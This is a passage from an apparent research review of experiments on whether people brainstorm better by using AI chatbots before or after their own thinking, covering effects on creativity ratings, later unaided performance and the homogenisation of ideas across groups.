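Before the task, participants spent two minutes listing uses for a brick. Each additional use predicted a final rating 0.12 to 0.16 points higher in the AI-first groups and 0.09 to 0.12 points higher in the human-first groups, with no relationship in the control group. People who had more ideas of their own therefore gained more from AI in either order. Fan and colleagues propose that early AI suggestions could support less creative people, while more creative people might benefit from waiting, but these figures don't support that division. Trust in AI made no significant difference.

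Twelve people gave interviews. One who had built on an early suggestion saw no need for "reinventing the wheel". Another, who had worked in environmental advocacy, recognised a suggestion as "standard policy talk" and added examples from experience. A third was proud of the final proposal but found it hard to say how much of it was their own. The advocate's interview suggests that knowing a field can help people use early suggestions without simply following them, but it is only one example.

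### When time is short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the better order depends on how much time people have. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision.

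A chatbot running GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to it for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for references to the documents and for judgements about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

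| When the chatbot was available | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third (AI-first) | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third (human-first) | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

When people had ten minutes, the AI-first group did significantly better than the human-first group. When they had 30, the human-first group did better, but no differences between groups were significant. There is good evidence that the effect of when people used AI depended on how much time they had. The extra 20 minutes helped people who started alone far more than people who started with AI.

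Late access did so badly in the short version because the chatbot appeared with just over three minutes left. People with late access added an average of only 0.68 arguments in that time, and 38% of them reported making little or no use of the chatbot. Early access let people get summaries of documents they would have struggled to finish reading.

The longer version suggests that people don't easily recover ideas lost to early AI use. The AI-first group used the chatbot for ten minutes and then worked alone for 20, the same amount of unaided time as the human-first group. If people could easily recover from early exposure to AI, those 20 minutes should have been about as productive as 20 minutes at the start. But the group scored only 0.71 points higher than people who had ten minutes in total.

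The arguments themselves suggest a similar loss. In the AI-first group, people in the longer version made only 0.28 more arguments that their chatbot hadn't mentioned than those in the shorter version. The increase was 1.80 in the human-first group and 2.10 among people without AI. This measure exaggerates the difference from people without AI, because it excludes arguments people thought of independently if their chatbot also mentioned them. The bias matters less when comparing the AI-first and human-first groups, because their chatbots mentioned similar numbers of valid arguments in the longer version (4.16 and 3.65, respectively). These results make a lasting loss within the session more plausible, although people in the AI-first group could also have made fewer new arguments because they put in less effort after the chatbot closed.

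In the longer version, late access to AI made essays more balanced but didn't raise total scores above those of people without AI. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 with late access, compared with 4.41 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments for it once they could use the chatbot, much as the human-first organiser uses AI to ask what she has missed.

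People who had AI throughout the longer session also returned to fewer documents while writing (an average of 2.42, compared with 3.63 for people without AI) and later remembered fewer of the documents' main points. They may not have noticed any change, because the groups rated their own critical thinking about the same.

Zhi and colleagues used a language model to score the essays, and it agreed reasonably well with one of the researchers on a sample of 100. A more important limitation for brainstorming is that the scoring relied on a fixed list of arguments in the documents, so a clever alternative to the company's offer would have earned nothing unless it was on the list. Zhi and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that the benefits of thinking first in Qin and colleagues' experiment might also disappear under time pressure.

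### Teams that search first and choose later

*Too Late to Prune* followed ideas through to a final choice. In the study, 148 teams of three students designed products by combining everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes on search, then 15 minutes on selection. Some had the AI assistant only for the search, some only for the selection, some for both, and some for neither.

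Four experts rated the creativity of the proposals. Teams that had AI early averaged 4.88, compared with 4.52 for teams that had it late and 4.39 for teams that had no AI. Having AI late was not clearly better than not having it at all. Teams that had AI throughout did about as well as those that had it early.

The teams' notes also provide some of the most direct evidence that AI displaces people's own ideas. By the end of the search, teams without AI had written down an average of 3.9 ideas. Teams with early AI had written down 19.8, but only 1.3 were their own, so they had apparently lost about 2.6 of their own ideas while gaining 18.6 from the assistant. The true loss could be smaller, because the researchers counted any idea that matched the assistant's output as the AI's, even if a team member might have thought of it too. Team members may also have mentioned some ideas in the team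 chat without writing them in their notes.

Thinking first did little to protect a team's ideas once it had access to AI. Teams that got AI only after the search had as many ideas of their own at that point as teams without AI, but only 11% of those ideas reappeared in the final submission, compared with 32% for teams without AI. About 5% of the text they submitted matched anything from before they had AI. The instructions told teams to select from the ideas they had, but many of these teams asked the AI for new ones. Such requests made up 29% of their questions, compared with 11% at the same stage for teams that had already used AI to search.

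The abandoned ideas weren't obviously better, since proposals that began before the selection stage were rated no higher than those that began during it. The larger disadvantage of waiting was having fewer ideas to choose from. Teams with early AI could cut about 20 ideas down to fewer than three proposals, and the best few of 20 should usually be better than the best few of four. The paper calculates that the larger pool would give an advantage of 0.46 points, on the simple assumption that everyone's ideas were equally good on average and teams chose perfectly. The actual difference between early AI and no AI was 0.49 points.

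Teams that used AI late received new ideas when they should already have been comparing and discarding ideas. They submitted an average of 3.6 proposals, versus 2.1 for teams without AI. *Too Late to Prune* argues that they kept late ideas without comparing them much because time was running out and the number of proposals counted slightly towards their score. An organisation that wants many proposals might prefer this result. When only each team's best proposal was considered, the advantage of early over late AI shrank to 0.22 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

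The comparison between early and late AI has several limitations. The assistant had hidden instructions to produce as many ideas as possible during the search but to refine and evaluate them during selection, so late teams received a different kind of help. Agreement among the experts was modest, and ratings of the same proposals by ten language models showed no difference between early and late AI. The experiment also didn't test having a team think alone for five minutes, use AI for ten and only then make its selection.

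*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* found that AI greatly increased creativity in the idea stage of design work, but this doesn't establish whether designers should start that stage by thinking without AI.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison project described in *Tool or Teammate?* addresses that question more directly. People first generate ideas alone or with AI, then continue with another person or an AI. The researchers score ideas for originality and feasibility and record who produced each one. They are still collecting data, but so far people have often produced more initial ideas without AI, while AI has appeared to improve the quality of brainstorming by adding detail and developing ideas further.

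The researchers also say that people put in less effort when they expect help from AI. This fits the programmer in Saghi and colleagues' study who could think better without AI to fall back on. But people who are about to join a group want to impress the others in it.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The table sets out the main results. The outcomes differ at least as much as the tasks do.

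| Experiment | Task | Contact with AI | Outcome | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Arguments for a health claim | On request, from the start or after three ideas | Number of ideas | Human-first, not significant |
| Same | Same | Same | Distance from AI's ideas, ownership | Human-first |
| Fan and colleagues | Proposals on plastic pollution | Fixed suggestions in round one or two | Expert ratings of creativity | AI-first |
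| Zhi and colleagues, 10 minutes | Essay based on documents | Chatbot for the first or last third | Points for reasoning and use of sources | AI-first |
| Same, 30 minutes | Same | Same | Same | Human-first, not significant |
| *Too Late to Prune* | Product proposals by teams | Chatbot during search or selection | Expert ratings of creativity | AI-first |

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different outcomes. In both experiments where experts rated the finished proposals for creativity, proposals scored higher when people used AI first. People who started with their own ideas did better when researchers measured how far their ideas were from the AI's or how much they felt the work was theirs. Both effects can occur in the same person. If the organiser builds her whole plan around the chatbot's refill scheme, she may submit a better plan than she would have written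 alone, but feel less like its author and never think of the trawler display.

Time explains some of the remaining differences in results. People need time to absorb AI suggestions and work them into what they already have. The ten-minute essay writers had little more than three minutes for this, and Fan and colleagues' human-first groups had one round, while the AI-first groups had two. Human-first work looked best in the 30-minute essays, where people had 20 minutes to think and another ten to revise. But the late-AI teams still had 25 minutes left when they got access to their assistant, and they did worse than the early-AI teams, so more time isn't enough by itself.

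The format of the final work also affects whether people keep their first ideas. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, saved ideas stayed on the list unless someone deleted them, so people could add AI ideas without giving up their own. The essay writers could likewise add a missing argument to an existing draft. Teams had to choose a few proposals to develop, and they dropped most of their early ideas when the AI offered new ones. Fan and colleagues invited people to rework their proposals or start again, and the proposals became more like the AI's text.

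*Too Late to Prune* offers a related explanation, that the effect of AI ideas depends on whether they arrive before or after people choose among their ideas. Both groups in Qin and colleagues' experiment got AI before any choice, so the comparison could reveal fixation but not the harm of choosing from too few ideas. This explanation fits the team results well, but the choice always came after 15 minutes, so the team experiment can't fully separate the effect of choosing from the effect of time. The explanation also doesn't account for the essay results, because people wrote continuously and had no separate selection stage.

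If the council wants a long list of options and the organiser has a free afternoon, she can write her own ideas, keep them on the page and then ask the chatbot for more. If the council wants one polished proposal in half an hour, asking the chatbot first will probably get her a better-rated one, but it will probably also be closer to what the chatbot would suggest to a neighbouring town.

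## What people can do afterwards without AI

The coastal-town organiser might plan this year's campaign with a chatbot, then have to come up with next year's ideas in a council meeting with no laptop. Most experiments that compare using AI before and after people think of their own ideas stop when the session ends, so they can't show whether the order she chose this year would affect how well she does in that meeting.

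People's dependence on AI shows only when they work without it. Suppose the organiser and a colleague both use the chatbot and submit equally good lists. Without it, one of them thinks of five good ideas and the other thinks of only one. The second person depends on the chatbot more, but nobody could have known that from the lists.

Someone can depend on a chatbot without having lost any skill. The organiser may always have struggled to think of more than one idea. She has lost skill only if she used to do better, or would do better now if she had practised without the chatbot.

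### The unassisted test

Researchers look for dependence with an unassisted test, a later task that everyone does without AI. They randomly assign some people to use AI and others to work alone, then give both groups the same new task. Suppose people who work alone score 50 out of 100 on average, and people with AI score 70. Once the AI is gone, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Score with AI | Same people later, without AI | People who never had AI |
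|---|---|---|---|
| The boost vanishes | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Lasting loss | 70 | 42 | 50 |
| Lasting gain | 70 | 58 | 50 |

The scores with AI are identical, so a study that measures only those scores can't distinguish these outcomes. The last column matters because people who work alone may improve with practice. If they rose to 56 while the former AI users stayed at 50, the AI users would have kept their old skill but missed six points of improvement.

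In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would give the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and skipped more of them. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a decision not to try.

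This experiment shows that an unassisted test measures willingness as well as skill. In brainstorming, a short list of ideas could reflect a lack of either. Suddenly losing the assistant, which the control group never experienced, may also have annoyed people. Waiting a day before the test would give that annoyance time to fade. Unlike brainstorming, fraction problems have right answers and standard methods, so the result is only indirect evidence about people's ability to think of ideas.

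### Thinking first, then working with ChatGPT

*Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that coming up with ideas before using AI can build skill. Wong and Qiu asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to think of their own ideas first and then work with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Everyone then invented a product without AI.

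On the first task, the students who used ChatGPT freely produced more creative solutions than either of the other groups. On the second task, they did only about as well as those who had never had ChatGPT. The think-first group did no better on the first task than the students who worked alone, but it beat both other groups on the second.

Producing their own ideas can't fully explain the think-first group's success. The students who worked alone, without AI, also had to produce their own ideas, but they did less well on the second task. The think-first group's extra benefit must have come from working on their ideas with ChatGPT, or from the instructions about how to work.

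Wong and Qiu also found that the free-use group most often told ChatGPT to generate the solution, while the think-first group more often used it to improve ideas they already had. This difference helped account for the think-first group's more original work later. But the researchers didn't randomly assign what students typed, and more motivated students may have been more willing to refine their ideas with ChatGPT and also have done better without it.

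The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking first, because the think-first group also received instructions on how to use ChatGPT. Two more groups would help separate these effects: one that thought first and then used ChatGPT freely, and one that used ChatGPT from the start but had to improve, develop and evaluate its ideas. A further group could follow the same steps without ChatGPT, which would show whether the students had simply learned a useful routine they could repeat on the next task.

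*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) offers some support for the idea that people learn more when they contribute their own thinking. Participants played a game scored by the number of discs they held, first with an AI assistant and then without it. The assistant improved their play while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. The exception was people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their turns, who held an average of 1.78 more discs per unassisted game than people who had never had the assistant. This evidence is limited because participants chose whether to think aloud, and the researchers examined several other patterns of behaviour as well.

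Among 97 participants, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (correlation of −0.307). People may also find it hard to notice that they depend on AI. After the unassisted games, those who had used AI rated their success higher than the control group did, although they hadn't reliably played better.

### Ideas, strategies and word puzzles

In two larger experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave some participants ready-made answers and others coaching. In the first, 460 people had two minutes to think of unusual uses for each of three objects. One group saw seven uses from GPT-4o. Another saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to change an existing thing, such as replacing a part or combining it with something else. A control group saw nothing. The AI text began to appear after five seconds, so in effect the AI came first for both groups that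 saw it.

Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute, to give them time to forget some of what they had read. Next, without AI, they thought of uses for a new object. The table compares each AI group's performance in this last round with the control group's.

| Unaided round | Shown ideas | Shown strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | No significant difference (p = 1.000) | Lower (p = 0.009) |
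| Number of ideas | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Individual diversity | No significant difference (p = 0.747) | Lower (p = 0.017) |

The two groups may still have differed in originality, despite the p-value of 1.000. The researchers compared three pairs of groups, so they used a Bonferroni correction to make chance differences less likely to look significant. The correction multiplies each p-value by three and caps the result at 1, so any uncorrected p-value above about 0.33 becomes 1.000. The researchers had also planned for only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small loss.

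During the assisted rounds, people who saw AI ideas produced lists no more original than the control group's, so they had no gain to lose afterwards. This was despite the AI's ideas scoring an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale, almost half a point above theirs. They saw seven AI ideas per round but submitted only about five ideas, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred to think of their own. The experiment therefore mainly tests the after-effects of reading AI ideas. It is less informative about people who let AI do the whole task, as many of Wong and Qiu's free users did.

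#### Word puzzles

In the second experiment, 640 participants took the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for one word that links three others. They spent a minute on each of three puzzles. One group saw GPT-4o's answer. Another saw words associated with each clue and was encouraged to find the link themselves. The control group had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more puzzles without help.

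People who saw the answers did best while they had them, but in the unaided round that followed they didn't differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.682). The guided group scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group in that round (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6, p = 0.005). The published statistics suggest that the researchers analysed each person's two answers as if they came from different people. If so, the result is probably somewhat less certain than it looks, because someone who solves one puzzle is more likely to solve the other.

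Guided participants also found the unaided puzzles harder, and their confidence in their own creativity fell more than twice as much as the control group's. They may have solved fewer puzzles partly because they gave up sooner. Everyone had to wait the full minute in the assisted rounds, but in the unaided rounds they could move on as soon as they submitted an answer.

#### What the abstract leaves out

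In the paper's experiments, the researchers tested four kinds of AI help: ideas, strategies, answers and guidance. Only the puzzle answers clearly improved people's performance while they had AI, and performance was significantly worse afterwards only for people who had been given strategies or guidance. These results support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's, which is that AI assistance can provide "short-term boosts in creativity" but may hinder people's independent performance later.

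In these experiments, coaching from a chatbot harmed people's later work without AI, while ready-made ideas and answers, which are what people usually get from a chatbot, caused no detectable loss. Kumar and colleagues make this distinction in their discussion, but someone who read only the abstract might think that a chatbot should coach people instead of answering them.

### Why guidance helped in one experiment and hurt in the other

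When they later worked without AI, Wong and Qiu's guided students did better than people who had never used it, while Kumar and colleagues' guided participants did worse. The guidance was very different in the two studies. Wong and Qiu's students began with their own ideas, which ChatGPT then helped them develop. Kumar and colleagues' participants saw AI text almost immediately and had to fit their thinking around it.

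Someone given strategies also had only two minutes to read all seven, choose one, use it to find uses for a tyre and type the results. People with strategies wrote significantly fewer ideas than the control group in those rounds. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the coaching was longer and more demanding to read than the direct help, and that tiredness may have lowered scores in the final round.

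The practice was different too. Participants had six minutes in total to learn how to use the strategies, with no chance to ask a question or get feedback. They then had to apply the strategies to a new object from memory. Their originality fell from the assisted rounds to the unaided one, which suggests they hadn't learned the strategies well enough to use them alone. Wong and Qiu's routine of thinking of ideas, improving them and evaluating them is probably easier to remember.

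The final tasks may also have favoured different skills. Inventing a product lets people develop and judge their ideas, which the think-first students had just practised. A two-minute list of uses leaves little time for that, and a word puzzle depends on finding one particular word. Kumar and colleagues suggest that guided participants came to rely on the associations the AI supplied and then struggled to produce their own.

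Neither paper tested these explanations separately. A first step could be to repeat the unusual-uses experiment with two coached groups, one that sees the strategies immediately and one that sees them after a minute of thinking of ideas alone. Both groups would need the same total time and the same unaided test.

### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer, randomly assigning 31 university students to a ChatGPT group and 30 to a control group. Every day for a week, the students did a three-minute Alternate Uses Task and an untimed problem, such as thinking of new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked unaided on the first and last days, and the ChatGPT group had help from GPT-4 on the five days in between. About a month later, everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI.

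The table shows results for the Alternate Uses Task. Each person's novelty score is the sum of the raters' novelty scores for their ideas, so longer lists tended to score higher. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between students' answers, so a higher value means the answers were more alike.

| Day | Novelty, control | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
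|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all unaided | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6, ChatGPT group has AI | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7, all unaided | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, all unaided | 2.40 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Novelty scores can be compared only within a day, because the objects changed between days and the day 30 figures appear to be on a different scale. On day 6, the ChatGPT group scored more than two and a half times as high as the control group. Most of that advantage disappeared the next day, and the remaining difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

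The results for day 30 are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues write that the groups didn't differ in creativity, but one of their tables shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users, by 3.69 points (p = 0.038). In another table, the averages differ by only 0.16.

Both tables could be right if one reports the average score per idea and the other reports each person's total score. The reported gaps in novelty and usefulness would then both fit if former ChatGPT users listed about 5.4 ideas each and the control group about 4.2. These estimates are close to the average number of categories each group covered, 5.39 and 4.27. In that case, former users had about one more idea each a month later, but their ideas were only slightly more novel on average.

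This is weak evidence of a lasting gain. The paper gives p-values for 11 comparisons from the two later unaided sessions, and only two, including this one, are below 0.05. The other is for the usefulness of the product solutions on day 7. It also favours the former ChatGPT users, although the paper's text reports no differences on that day. With so many comparisons, either result could be due to chance.

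The ChatGPT group showed no sign of a lasting loss of individual creativity, however. The control group had practised unaided for five days while the ChatGPT group had help, yet it did no better on day 7. If using ChatGPT had deprived students of much useful practice, the control group should have done better.

#### Similarity that lasted

The paper's more worrying result is that students who had used ChatGPT continued to give more similar answers than the other group after they stopped. The gap in similarity was 0.15 on day 6, 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30, and Liu and colleagues report the day 30 gap as highly significant. The groups were almost equally diverse on day 1, so the gap doesn't seem to have existed from the start.

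The students may have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT gave and looked for similar ones. That would be a lasting form of fixation, and it could make a group's ideas more alike without making any one person's ideas worse.

A group of 31 people makes 465 pairs, and each person belongs to 30 of them, so one student who gives very typical answers makes 30 pairs more similar. Treating the pairs as independent evidence would make the result look too certain, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

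They also counted strings of text that appeared in more than one answer, and again found more overlap among former ChatGPT users on day 30 (2.34 compared with 1.45). But the novelty scores suggest that these students wrote longer lists, and longer lists are more likely to contain matching text.

A third analysis placed the answers on a two-dimensional map and measured how much of it each group covered. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users covered less of the map than the control group (0.15 compared with 0.23). On day 7, the two groups covered the same area on the Alternate Uses Task. On the product problem, the ChatGPT group covered only about half as much as the control group on day 1, before anyone had used ChatGPT in the study. These results therefore give only patchy support to the claim of lasting similarity.

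According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined results from earlier research and found preliminary evidence that the similarity in people's creative output carries over to later tasks without AI.

#### The claim of permanent damage

In *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, Baskan points out that Liu and colleagues' study doesn't seem to show that using ChatGPT permanently damages creativity. Viral posts about the study had claimed that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months might have suffered such damage.

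maroffo (2026), in *The word permanent isn't in the paper*, explains that damage would mean falling below one's original level, whereas these students lost only the boost that ChatGPT had given them. The last test also came after about a month, far too soon to establish that anything was permanent. But the paper's abstract did invite a pessimistic reading, because it concluded that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". That conclusion rests on the similarity of the group's ideas, and the study found no decline in individual students' creativity.

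Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, said the ChatGPT group was still significantly more creative at the end, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis*. This matches the paper's table of test results but contradicts its text. Given the number of comparisons, it is safer to say that the study found no loss than that it found a gain.

### How short the tests are

These experiments say little about the effects of using AI for years, because most gave people very little of it.

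| Experiment | AI use before the test | Wait before the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, unusual uses | Three rounds of two minutes | One minute |
| Kumar and colleagues, word puzzles | Three rounds of one minute | One minute |
| Wong and Qiu | One product problem | Not a long-term follow-up |
| Liu and colleagues | Two tasks a day for five days | One day, then about a month |

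People are unlikely to lose a skill they have built up over years by reading a chatbot's suggestions for six minutes, so finding no loss after such a short time is weak evidence that regular use is safe. If people do perform worse afterwards, they may be tired or still thinking about what they have just read, so this isn't strong evidence of lasting harm. Kumar and colleagues note that prolonged use at work could have larger effects than their brief sessions.

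Researchers could test this better by following people through several months of ordinary work and giving them unaided tasks before, during and after. They could also have people who got worse practise without AI for a while, to check whether their skill came back. Few people would agree to avoid chatbots for half a year, but researchers could randomly assign each person one regular task to do unaided. The organiser might plan her campaigns with a chatbot but think of her fundraising ideas alone, while a colleague did the opposite.

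Beginners would need a separate study. Testing a trainee copywriter before and after she used AI wouldn't show that she had failed to learn a skill, because her unaided work might stay the same or even improve slightly. Researchers would have to compare her with trainees who learned to write slogans without AI.

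## Individual gains and lost variety across a group

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that using ChatGPT may make a group's ideas more alike without making any one person's ideas worse. For a council collecting proposals from a town, that overlap may matter as much as the quality of each person's proposals.

### How everyone can improve while the pool shrinks

Suppose the coastal-town organiser asks ten volunteers for five ideas each. Working alone, all ten list a beach clean-up, and each adds four ideas that nobody else lists. Their 50 entries contain 41 different ideas (1 + 10 × 4).

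Now suppose all ten ask a chatbot first and take the same three ideas from its list, none of which they would have thought of themselves. Each then adds two ideas that nobody else has. The organiser again receives 50 entries, but only 23 different ideas (3 + 10 × 2). If judges give every human idea 5 out of 10 and every chatbot idea 7, each volunteer's average rises from 5 to 6.2, but the organiser has lost almost half her options.

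The volunteers could also write five ideas alone, keep them all and then add the chatbot's three. The last column of the table shows collective diversity, assuming that any two different ideas have a similarity of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Entries | Different ideas | Average rating | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 | 41 | 5.00 | 0.77 |
| AI-first, three of five ideas from the chatbot | 50 | 23 | 6.20 | 0.71 |
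| Human-first, three chatbot ideas added | 80 | 44 | 5.75 | 0.75 |

The human-first volunteers have the most ideas between them, yet they score lower for diversity than the volunteers who worked alone because their lists all include the same three additions. Most experiments report diversity as average similarity or distance, so a lower score doesn't prove that a group has fewer ideas.

The AI-first volunteers would produce more different ideas as a group if they chose different items from the chatbot's list, but a ten-item list can't add more than ten ideas to the pool, however many people use it. A hundred volunteers working alone in the same way would have 401 different ideas, while a hundred who each took three from the chatbot and added two of their own would have at most 210.

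### Early evidence from stories and toys

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found this pattern in fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned 95 to write unaided, 100 to have the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 to have the option of up to five. Most people who had the option used it. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, before learning which writers had access to AI.

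Raters scored stories by writers who could get one AI idea 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness here meant how publishable the story seemed. For writers who could get five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who had done poorly on a short word test of creativity gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

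Doshi and Hauser also used text embeddings to score how similar each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 when they had access to five, so the option of more ideas made little difference. Both increases are modest, at about a tenth of the range among unaided stories.

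They compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Similarly, each of the organiser's volunteers gets a better list by asking the chatbot, but none of them can see that nine other people are submitting the same three ideas.

Each writer produced only one story, so the experiment couldn't show whether individuals' own ideas also became less varied. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) tested this in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* by having people list many ideas with two tools, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Oblique Strategies. Oblique Strategies is a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt, with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

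The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed results from the 33 who followed the instructions. Each person used both tools, in random order, and had eight minutes for each of four problems. They suggested improvements to a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle, and imagined what would happen if gravity became very weak or if fog hid everything except people's feet.

| Average | ChatGPT | Oblique Strategies | p-value |
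|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from everyone's average idea | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.038 |
| Distance from the person's own average idea | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.352 |
| Number of ideas | 8.39 | 7.32 | 0.044 |
| Categories covered | 8.58 | 6.77 | 0.001 |
| Ideas nobody else had | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.108 |
| Responsibility people took for their ideas | 48% | 64% | 0.003 |

When people used ChatGPT, their ideas were more like other people's, but each person's list was about as varied as before. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the overlap arose because ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, not because it made individuals fixate. One participant, tired of repeats from ChatGPT, said, "I want different more." The researchers suggest that people can see when their own list is repetitive and do something about it, but they can't see anyone else's list.

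The argument against fixation is weaker than the evidence of overlap. Thirty-three people are too few to rule out a small narrowing of individual lists. The lists also included ideas from ChatGPT, which could have made up for a narrower range in people's own ideas. People came up with more ideas in more categories with ChatGPT, and ideas that nobody else had did not drop significantly. The group may have repeated ideas more without producing fewer different ones, as in the human-first row of the volunteers' table.

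People who used the cards also got similar prompts, but their ideas overlapped less. Anderson and colleagues think this is because people have to decide what "Turn it upside down" means for a jigsaw, and they will decide differently. A finished suggestion leaves less to interpret.

### Nine people and one castle

Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help, and reported that ChatGPT users' answers were more creative. The gains ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations, from fairly small to very large. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis on the original data and got the same main results.

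Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch used data from five of these experiments to compare people's answers with each other. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas, while every idea from people who didn't use it was unique. Nine ChatGPT users, working independently, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

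Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. The pattern is consistent, but the comparisons aren't all independent because many use the same answers. One experiment showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that its task may have been too constrained for answers to vary much even without ChatGPT, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*

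People who combined their own thinking with web searches produced the most unique concepts, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). This differs from the earlier finding that people with internet access tended to have less diverse ideas as a group. Searching may help or hurt depending on whether people find the same pages, and there is probably no obvious page about a toy made from a brick and a fan.

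#### Whether better prompts would help

Users may have caused some of the overlap. Meincke and colleagues found that people often typed similar requests, and the same request tends to get similar answers. Terwiesch recommends varying the wording of requests, since this takes almost no effort.

A study of sustainability ideas by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues supports this advice. It compared a crowd working without AI with one person using a language model. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, the crowd's ideas were more novel overall, but the gap closed when the person told the model after each answer to tackle a different problem and propose a different solution. However, raters judged novelty one idea at a time, so this doesn't establish that the AI-assisted ideas were as varied as a set as the crowd's.

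Meincke also suggests using several models, but people who each use a different chatbot might still submit overlapping lists of ideas. PsyPost reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests. On most tests, each chatbot did about as well as an average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

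#### The average effect is smaller

The toy result is an extreme case. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with and without generative AI. On average, AI made people's work more alike, but the effect was small. The paper found no sign that a tendency to publish only positive results explained the effect.

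The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Planning a campaign against plastic waste is closer to the transport problem, so the volunteers' ideas might overlap more than those of people in a typical laboratory test of divergent thinking.

### When AI ideas made a crowd more varied

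*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a large experiment. In it, 844 volunteers from more than 40 countries did a version of the Alternate Uses Task. They came mainly from a newsletter for creative professionals and a Reddit forum about interesting websites. Each person did up to five rounds, each with a different object. In every round, they ranked example ideas by creativity and then submitted one of their own.

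The researchers varied the examples:

- In the control condition, all six examples came from people.
- With low exposure, a few came from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5.
- With high exposure, many did.

Low and high exposure each had one version that labelled the AI ideas and one that didn't. Each person went through all five conditions in random order.

The human examples were the latest ideas from previous participants in the same condition. The first person in a chain saw ideas from an older dataset, and the next saw five of those plus the first person's idea. This continued for 20 people, and then the chain started again. This let Ashkinaze and colleagues study how ideas changed as people built on one another's.

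High exposure to AI ideas made people's ideas more different from each other. The effect size was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every diversity value in one condition exceeds every value in the other. Low exposure had an effect only without labels, and it was much smaller (0.11). Originality scores from a language model trained on human ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.97).

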